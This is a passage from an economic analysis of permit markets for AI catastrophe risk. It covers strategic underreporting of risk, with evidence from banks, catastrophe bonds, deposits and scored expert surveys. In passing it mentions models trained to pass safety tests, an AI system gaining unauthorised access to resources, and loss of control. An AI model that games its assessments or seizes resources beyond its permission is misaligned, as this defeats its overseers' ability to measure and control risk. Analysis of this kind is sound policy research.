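Suppose A lowers its assessed risk before abatement from 80 units to 60 without making anything safer. The permit price falls from $50 million to $40 million. A now cuts only 40 units and can sell 10 of its 30 free permits, which leaves it $850 million better off. The developers together still surrender 100 permits but now create 120 units of risk. If all three understated their risk by a quarter, the price would fall to $25 million and the true total would be 150 units. An observer might conclude from the lower price that AI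 had become safer or that safety had become cheaper, when the risk had risen by half.

Moving the price costs A $150 million, while understating its risk earns it $850 million, so understatement is the more serious threat. It is also harder to detect in the market, because A would bid and trade exactly as if its systems had improved.

### What banks did with their own risk estimates

Banks have faced a similar temptation to underestimate risk. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, and riskier loans need more of it. Under the international Basel II rules, which European countries introduced from 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate this risk. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement, much as a lower risk estimate would mean that an AI developer needed fewer permits.

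Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so some loans came under the banks' models while others were still under the old fixed rules. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often than the other loans, although the banks held less capital against them.

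Honest mistakes could explain some of this, but the banks also charged higher interest on the loans that their models treated as safe. This suggests that they knew about the extra risk and gave regulators a lower figure than the one they used to set interest rates. The finding is relevant to learning what developers believe, because the banks' private beliefs showed up in the price of the loans, where underestimating the risk would have cost the banks money.

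*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the risk estimates that American banks made for the same shared loans. These estimates should have been close, but banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and their estimates were worse at explaining the loans' interest rates. This method would be hard to apply to AI, because developers don't share models. The nearest substitute would be AI Futures Project's proposal to have several assessors examine the same company, which could expose a lenient assessor but not a developer that had misled all of them.

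Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied how banks report their trading risk in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). Each bank reports a loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred, and regulators count how often it does. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure more often in the following quarter, and the understatement was worst when the whole financial system was under strain. Regulators can raise a bank's capital charge by a third if its losses exceed the reported figure ten or more times in a year, but a bank that is short of capital today may prefer to take that risk.

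An AI developer would not set its own assessed risk, so it would have less freedom than the banks had. However, assessors would depend on the developer for much of their evidence, as with OpenAI's simulation on internal tasks, which only the company could have run. The incentive to understate risk would also rise with the permit price, so a regulator that tightened the cap would strengthen it. If the price rose from $50 million to $90 million, the gain from removing one unit on paper would rise by about the same amount. If developers behaved as the banks did, their figures would be least reliable when permits were most expensive.

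A falling price could then mean that developers had found ways to lower their assessed risk without lowering the actual risk, and a regulator that loosened the cap in response would add to the error. To check, the regulator could ask the assessors to rescore last year's systems with this year's methods. If A's unchanged model dropped from 80 units to 60, the method would have become more lenient, and the regulator could reduce the cap to match. But this check would miss a developer that did not influence the method and instead trained its new models to pass the tests.

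## Risks that are never resolved or observed

Rescoring old models can show that assessors have become more lenient, but not that their original figures were right. In most markets, people can check such estimates against events. A car insurer that charges too little soon finds out, because its customers have accidents every week. But a catastrophe as rare as the cap allows might not happen for thousands of years, and a bad enough one would leave nobody to collect on a bet. Permits also depend on the assessors' figures, which nobody compares with an outcome.

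### What quiet years can show

Suppose the assessors put the whole industry's risk at 100 units, or one in 10,000 a year, while a critic thinks it is one in 1,000. If the annual risk $p$ never changes, the chance of $T$ quiet years in a row is $(1-p)^T$. Quiet years are slightly more likely if the assessors are right. For the record to favour them by 20 to 1, $T$ must satisfy

$$\left(\frac{0.9999}{0.999}\right)^T = 20$$

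Taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln 0.9999 - \ln 0.999} = \frac{2.9957}{0.0009005} \approx 3{,}327$$

An observer who began undecided would therefore need about 3,300 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the assessors' favour. After ten such years, the odds would be only 1.009 to 1, which is a 50.2% chance that the assessors are right.

Years without a catastrophe can rule out only very large annual risks. If we reject a risk when it gives the observed run of years less than a 5% chance, a decade without a catastrophe rules out only annual risks above about 26%. If the critic had claimed an annual risk of one in 100, ruling it out would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and one in ten would take about 28.

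Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the risk being the same every year. Developers replace their models often, so ten years without a catastrophe from old models may be little evidence about the risk from the next one. Extinction is even harder to learn about from experience, because nobody would be left to observe it, and philosophers disagree about whether survival is then evidence of safety.

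Smaller incidents provide evidence faster. If a serious loss of control over an AI system happens 100 times as often as the catastrophe, the assessors' figure implies a 1% chance of such an incident each year and the critic's implies 10%. About 31 years without one would then favour the assessors' figure by 20 to 1. However, the factor of 100 is a guess about how often incidents turn into catastrophes, and counting incidents can't confirm it.

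Lemoine's permit traders act on what they know, and so affect prices, only if the regulator will later learn the true harm. A regulator that relied on the record of catastrophes would not learn it within any trader's lifetime.

### What money is worth after a catastrophe

The earlier example of a developer with logarithmic utility showed that a contract on a catastrophe can be worth far more or far less than its probability suggests. To put this generally, suppose a trader assigns the catastrophe a probability $q$. An extra dollar is worth $m_1$ to the trader if it happens and $m_0$ if it does not. The most that the trader would pay for a contract worth $1 in the catastrophe is $v$, where

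$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If a dollar is worth the same whether or not the catastrophe happens, $v$ equals $q$. But a trader who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 and would value money ten times as much after the catastrophe pays about a tenth of a cent, the same as a trader who thinks the chance is one in 1,000 and would value money the same in both cases. If the catastrophe kills everyone, $m_1$ is zero, and so is $v$.

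Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of money depends on the state of the world. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler's *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, collected in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 2012) shows that the probability a person states can depend on the payment for the answer and on anything else the person stands to gain or lose from the event. A bet reveals a belief accurately only if the stakes are small and the bettor's fortune doesn't otherwise depend on the event. The second condition clearly fails for an AI developer, whose fortune depends on whether a catastrophe happens.

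Trading makes the problem worse, because someone who can buy contracts freely at 1 cent keeps buying until one more is worth exactly 1 cent to them. Every such trader would then say that another contract is worth 1 cent, whatever they believed about the risk.

Comparing the price of a bet on human survival with the price of a bond wouldn't measure the risk of extinction either. A contract that pays $1 next year only if humanity survives is worth the same as a bond that pays $1 next year regardless, because nobody could spend the bond's dollar after extinction.

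The distortion is much smaller for a smaller disaster. If an AI cyberattack caused $1 billion in damage, a dollar would still buy about as much as before for an investor with no connection to the attack, so a contract on that event could have a meaningful price.

### Forecasting the assessor

Permit holders avoid the problem of worthless winnings, but their trades depend on an assessed risk that no event ever confirms or refutes. Suppose A knows that its true risk is 800 units, but all the evidence the assessors are likely to see points to 80. A contract that pays $1 per unit of A's next assessed risk would then be worth $80. A trader who paid $800 for it would lose $720, despite being right about the danger.

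Lemoine similarly argues that carbon traders try to predict whatever the regulator chooses to measure. He sees this as useful, since the regulator could, for example, count harm that does not appear in economic output. But his regulator measures damage after it has happened. Those measurements may be imprecise, but they are right on average, so their errors tend to cancel out over the years. If an assessor overlooks the same danger every year, the errors do not cancel out.

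Assessors would learn little by taking the market price into account. Suppose their next figure is the average of what their own evidence suggests, 80 units, and what the contract price implies. If the contract traded at $100, the assessors would report 90 units, so traders would sell it. Traders would keep selling at any price above $80, and the price would settle there, at the figure the assessors would have reached without the market. If the assessors instead simply adopted the market's figure, any price would prove correct. Either way, the contract gives A no reason to reveal the other 720 units.

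### Bets paid in advance

Winnings from a bet on human extinction would be worthless after the event, but they can be paid beforehand. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) describes such a bet. Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, paid $100 in 2017 to Yudkowsky, who has long warned that it will. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that is out of human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface.

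The pessimist gets the money while it is still useful, but the bet is also a loan, so its terms reveal a belief only after an allowance for interest. Suppose money earns 2% a year above inflation. After 13 years, $100 becomes

$$100 \times 1.02^{13} = 129.36$$

Repaying $200 has an average cost of $129.36 if the probability of having to repay is 129.36 / 200, or 64.7%. The bet therefore breaks even at about a 35% chance that the world ends. Someone should take Yudkowsky's side if they think the chance is higher and Caplan's if they think it is lower.

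The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 5.5%, $100 grows to $200 in 13 years without any bet, so Caplan describes his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. Anyone who would otherwise have to borrow at 6% above inflation would do better taking Yudkowsky's side, even if they think the world is perfectly safe, since an ordinary $100 loan would mean repaying $213.

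A shorter bet is less sensitive to interest. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030. The table uses four years for this bet, although it lasts slightly less.

| Interest rate above inflation | Break-even chance, 13-year bet | Break-even chance, 4-year bet |
|---|---|---|
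| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

Colburn's acceptance is therefore better evidence of a strong belief than Yudkowsky's was. Each bet still gives only a threshold for the bettor's belief, and people also bet for reasons other than money. Yudkowsky's terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world. That was presumably a joke, but publicity and reputation were probably worth more to both men than $100.

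Caplan adds that people who expect doom should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is some evidence that their beliefs are weaker than they say, but less than he suggests. Banks limit how much people can borrow, a person who thinks doom is 30% likely still has to plan for the 70% chance that it doesn't happen, and many people would rather spend their time trying to prevent a catastrophe than enjoying themselves before it.

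A regulator could offer AI developers the same kind of deal, lending them money that they would repay only if the catastrophe had not happened, and see how much they would promise to repay. This might expose a company that privately thought the chance was 30%, but it could not measure risks near the cap. At 2% interest, the fair repayment on $100 after a year is $102 if there is no danger and $102.01 if the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. Lenders normally add much more than a penny to cover the chance that a company will go bankrupt for ordinary reasons. A developer short of cash would also promise a high repayment, even if it was not worried about AI.

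### Catastrophe bonds

Another approach is to trade the risk of disasters small enough that someone could pay for the damage afterwards. Catastrophe bonds do this for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers proposes one for AI. The developer sets up a separate company that holds investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a disaster covered by the bond happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage.

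The coupon should rise with investors' estimate of the danger, but it is much higher than the loss they expect. According to historical data cited by AI Frontiers, investors have received roughly two to five times the expected loss, and more when a risk is new or hard to model. An observer who saw a 12% coupon and knew only this range could conclude that investors expected to lose between 2.4% and 6% of their money a year. That estimate of the danger is imprecise, but the permit price alone cannot provide one.

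For AI, the proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. It adds four to six times that amount to get a coupon of 10% to 14%, which is five to seven times what investors would expect to lose. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would cover about $350 million to $500 million.

The coupon would also include the kind of distortion Kadane and Winkler describe. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall, so investors would lose money on the bond when their other investments were doing badly. They would therefore want a higher coupon, even if they did not think the disaster was any more likely. AI Frontiers predicts that some of them would protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

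What triggers the payment affects what the coupon measures:

- Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow, and the coupon would partly reflect how investors expected judges to rule.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, would settle quickly, but someone has to decide which measurements really indicate a disaster.
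- Total losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which company was to blame, but the coupon would then reveal little about any one developer.

The AI Frontiers proposal would also raise or lower each developer's coupon according to an independent index of its safety. This would reward safer companies, but that part of the coupon would only reflect a developer's index score. To learn what investors think, a regulator would need a part of the coupon that the index doesn't affect.

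A more serious objection is that investors know less than developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that catastrophe bonds would not work well as a way to combine scattered private information about AI's worst risks, because the bonds are too complex and AI companies know too much more than everyone else. Someone must still do the expensive work of measuring the risk first. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, partly because investors must put up the full amount in advance. Insurers may not be well informed either. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses said they had mature rules for AI agents.

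AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this could be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally refuse because they couldn't understand the product.

How much cover a developer chooses to buy could reveal more about its beliefs than the coupon does. At a 12% coupon, a developer that expects a 2% annual loss pays six times what the cover is worth on average, while one that privately expects 20% pays less than it is worth. If a developer suddenly bought far more cover without any change in its legal exposure, observers would have reason to worry. Investors would notice too, and would raise the coupon or refuse to sell. A law requiring every developer to buy the same amount would make the market larger but remove this signal.

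### Letting insurers bet against each other

An insurer's premium reflects only its own estimate of the risk, and an optimistic insurer can win the business by charging too little. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover against a defined incident. Insurer X thinks the chance is 5% and Insurer Y thinks it is 9%. The developer buys from X for $51 million, and Y's opinion has no effect on the price. A secondary risk market would let insurers like Y profit from correcting the price.

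Under the scheme, X must also offer $1 billion of the same risk for sale in small slices. The first $10 million costs half a cent per dollar of cover, the next $10 million costs 1.5 cents, and so on. X buys back the slices that cost less than 5 cents because it thinks they are worth more. Y buys the $40 million that costs between 5.5 and 8.5 cents per dollar, for a total of $2.8 million. X expects to pay out $2 million on these slices and Y expects to collect $3.6 million, so each expects to gain $0.8 million. The trade implies a market estimate of about 7%, between their two estimates. If X's 5% is closer to the truth, money moves from Y to X over time, so better forecasters gain influence.

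The scheme's inventor considers it half-baked. X could buy back all the slices, so that the price reflected only its own opinion. Requiring X to offer them to rivals first would probably fix this. The scheme also ties up twice as much capital, and it doesn't by itself make the developer pay the 7% price instead of X's. Y also gains if the incident happens, which could tempt someone to cause it.

The inventor's main doubt is that nobody would collect on a bet that everyone dies, so the market would work only for questions that get an answer, such as the result of a lawsuit. The inventor also considered selling a limited number of permits to train AI systems, but these would tend to go to whoever expected to earn most from success, whereas the aim is to favour whoever others think least likely to fail.

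It is also unclear who would know enough to act as Insurer Y, though rival developers might. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI companies could insure one another through a jointly owned mutual, as American nuclear operators do. If members voted on each other's premiums, the results would reflect the opinions of people who build similar systems. But members would also have an interest in making competitors pay more, so the mutual would need independent staff to check the figures.

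### Deposits that shrink as harm appears

Lemoine's carbon shares come closest to a price for expected harm. A company that emits a ton of carbon dioxide pays a deposit and receives a tradable share. Each year, the regulator measures the damage from climate change, keeps part of the deposit's earnings as a charge for it, and pays the rest to whoever holds the share. If traders expect heavy damage, they expect small payments, so the share's price is low. The difference between the deposit and the share's price is the market's estimate of all future charges.

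Such a share could be attached to each unit of AI risk. If the deposit is $100 million and earns 5%, it yields $5 million a year. If traders expect the regulator to keep $1.5 million of that every year, the holder would receive $3.5 million a year. The share is then worth $70 million, and the expected harm is the remaining $30 million. If traders later expect the regulator to keep $2 million a year, the share falls to $60 million and the expected harm rises to $40 million.

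The cost of abatement doesn't enter this calculation, which is the scheme's main attraction. Lemoine adds that companies pay in advance, so they can't escape the charge by going bankrupt. Every new emission also creates a share that somebody has to value, so the market should have enough traders, unlike many prediction markets. In his simulations of the American economy, the price implied by carbon shares was more accurate than a tax based on the regulator's own data, because it drew on what people in different industries knew. It was still less accurate than pooling everyone's information directly, because traders hold back for fear that others know more, some trade for unrelated reasons, and cautious traders bet too little.

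The scheme depends on harm that appears gradually. Carbon dioxide stays in the air and does some damage every year, and a regulator can estimate that damage from economic output and temperature. A unit of AI risk usually causes no harm that a regulator can measure. If the regulator kept money only after a catastrophe, the annual charge would be zero until one happened, even if the risk was high.

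The deposit would also be far too small. Lemoine's scheme works best when the deposit covers the worst case. For carbon, he calculates that a deposit of $250 a ton, about twice the expected harm, would be enough in all but the worst 10% of cases. If an AI catastrophe would do $50 trillion of damage, a one-in-a-million chance of it means $50 million in expected harm. But the holder of a share could lose at most the $100 million deposit. At a total risk of one in 10,000 a year, the expected loss would be only about $10,000 a year, so the danger would hardly affect the share price.

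The regulator could instead base shares of the annual charge on smaller incidents that developers caused, or on the assessors' latest view of old systems. Incidents would measure a real but lesser danger, while relying on the assessors' view would bring back the problem of forecasting the assessors' judgments.

### Paying people for their forecasts

Some methods pay people for stating their beliefs without ever checking those beliefs against what happens. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes one as part of a government insurance programme. Any company training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the probability and severity of various disasters. A government agency would estimate the harm, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities. By contrast, American nuclear operators used to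 pay the government fees based only on the maximum power of their plants, which gave them no reason to be more careful.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment rule published by the psychologist Drazen Prelec in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. They earn more when their answer is surprisingly common, meaning more common than people predicted. If $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of respondents who chose answer $k$ and $\bar{y}_k$ is the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean), this part of the payment is proportional to

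$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

Suppose respondents must say whether a disaster's annual probability is above one in 1,000. If 30% say yes when people had predicted 20%, each "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. The other 70% say no, against a prediction of 80%, so each "no" scores −0.13. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The rule works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so they expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted. Honest answers therefore have the highest expected payment if enough of the other respondents are honest.

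Respondents receive their money soon after the survey, so its value after a catastrophe does not matter. Developers could also report what their secret test results imply without disclosing the results. And the survey would produce a stated probability, which nobody would have to separate from abatement costs.

Developers would still want to understate the risk, because a higher estimate means higher fees. Trout suggests paying much more for the survey answers, or leaving a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. Under the second option, developers could all lower their fees by agreeing to give low answers, but each would gain from breaking the agreement, since a high answer would raise only its competitors' fees. Developers could then exaggerate the risk instead, so most respondents would have to be independent experts. The scheme would also need fines for collusion, rewards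 for whistleblowers and a ban on surveying the experts privately beforehand. Trout says the method needs more testing, although the available studies fit the theory.

The rule works well for opinions that many people share but badly for information that only one respondent has, and this weakness matters especially here. Suppose A alone has seen a frightening test. If one respondent in 100 says "high" when people had predicted that 5% would, that answer scores −1.61, while "low" scores 0.04. A knows that nobody else has seen the test, so it expects to lose money by answering honestly.

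*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay forecasters even if nobody ever learns the outcome. Forecasters state a probability one after another, and each can see the earlier forecasts. After every forecast there is some chance that the market closes. Most forecasters are then paid according to how close they were to the last forecast, and the last few receive a fixed sum. The last forecast is used in place of the actual outcome because the person who made it has seen all the others and has evidence of their own. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% should expect a better-informed person to say 2% on average, so 2% is their best answer.

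This could reveal a secret if later forecasters took A's report seriously. But they might also believe a false report, and scoring A against the final forecast would then reward the lie. The design needs later forecasters to have enough information of their own, which is doubtful when one company has evidence that no one else can see. Forecasters could also all settle on the same comfortable number, and nothing in the payments would show that they had done so.

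When probabilities are small, a forecaster loses little by lying. Suppose the market pays according to a logarithmic score, $y \ln x + (1-y)\ln(1-x)$, where $x$ is a forecaster's report and $y$ is the final forecast. Even if the market paid $1 billion for each point of score, A would lose only about $3,000 by reporting 60 units when the final forecast is 80. In the three-developer example, A would gain $850 million by lowering its official figure from 80 units to 60. No realistic market payment could outweigh that gain, so a developer's forecast should never help to set its own assessed risk.

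### A second price beside the permit price

A regulator could run a catastrophe bond alongside the permit market with little interference between them. If a bond covered $500 million of A's losses in the capped catastrophe, one risk unit would change the value of that cover by about $500, which is negligible next to a $50 million permit. The permit price would still mainly reflect abatement costs and expected rules, while the coupon would reflect investors' views of the insured disaster. Insurers could trade parts of the same risk among themselves to correct an unusually optimistic estimate. But most of these traders would be outsiders, so the coupon would reveal little about developers' private beliefs.

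Deposits would directly lower the permit price, but an observer could correct for this by adding back the expected loss on the deposit. In the earlier example, a share sells for $70 million against a $100 million deposit, so a developer using one risk unit would give up $30 million on the deposit as well as the price of the permit. It would abate until the cost of abating one more unit equaled the sum of the two. Under the cap of 100 permits that cost is $50 million, so the permit would sell for $20 million. If traders came to expect more harm and the share fell to $60 million, the permit would fall to $10 million.

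| | Before | After traders expect more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Permit price | $20 million | $10 million |
| Deposit minus share price | $30 million | $40 million |
| Marginal abatement cost (the sum) | $50 million | $50 million |

Observers who saw both prices could tell that the cost of safety had not changed and that traders had become more worried. From the permit price alone, they would conclude that safety had become cheaper. This scheme separates cost from belief more clearly than any of the others, but it would work only for harm that the regulator could measure as it happened.

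For an irreversible catastrophe, a scored survey is the most practical supplement to permits, although it produces a stated probability, not a market price. The regulator would have to keep the survey separate from the assessors' figures, so that nobody could reduce the number of permits they need by giving a low answer. It could also question staff individually instead of asking each company for one answer, and keep their answers from their employers. If 20 of 100 respondents worked at A and had seen the same frightening test result, they could expect one another to answer "high". If the other respondents had predicted that 8% would answer "high", each honest "high" would score 0.92, whereas a lone insider giving the same answer would have lost money.
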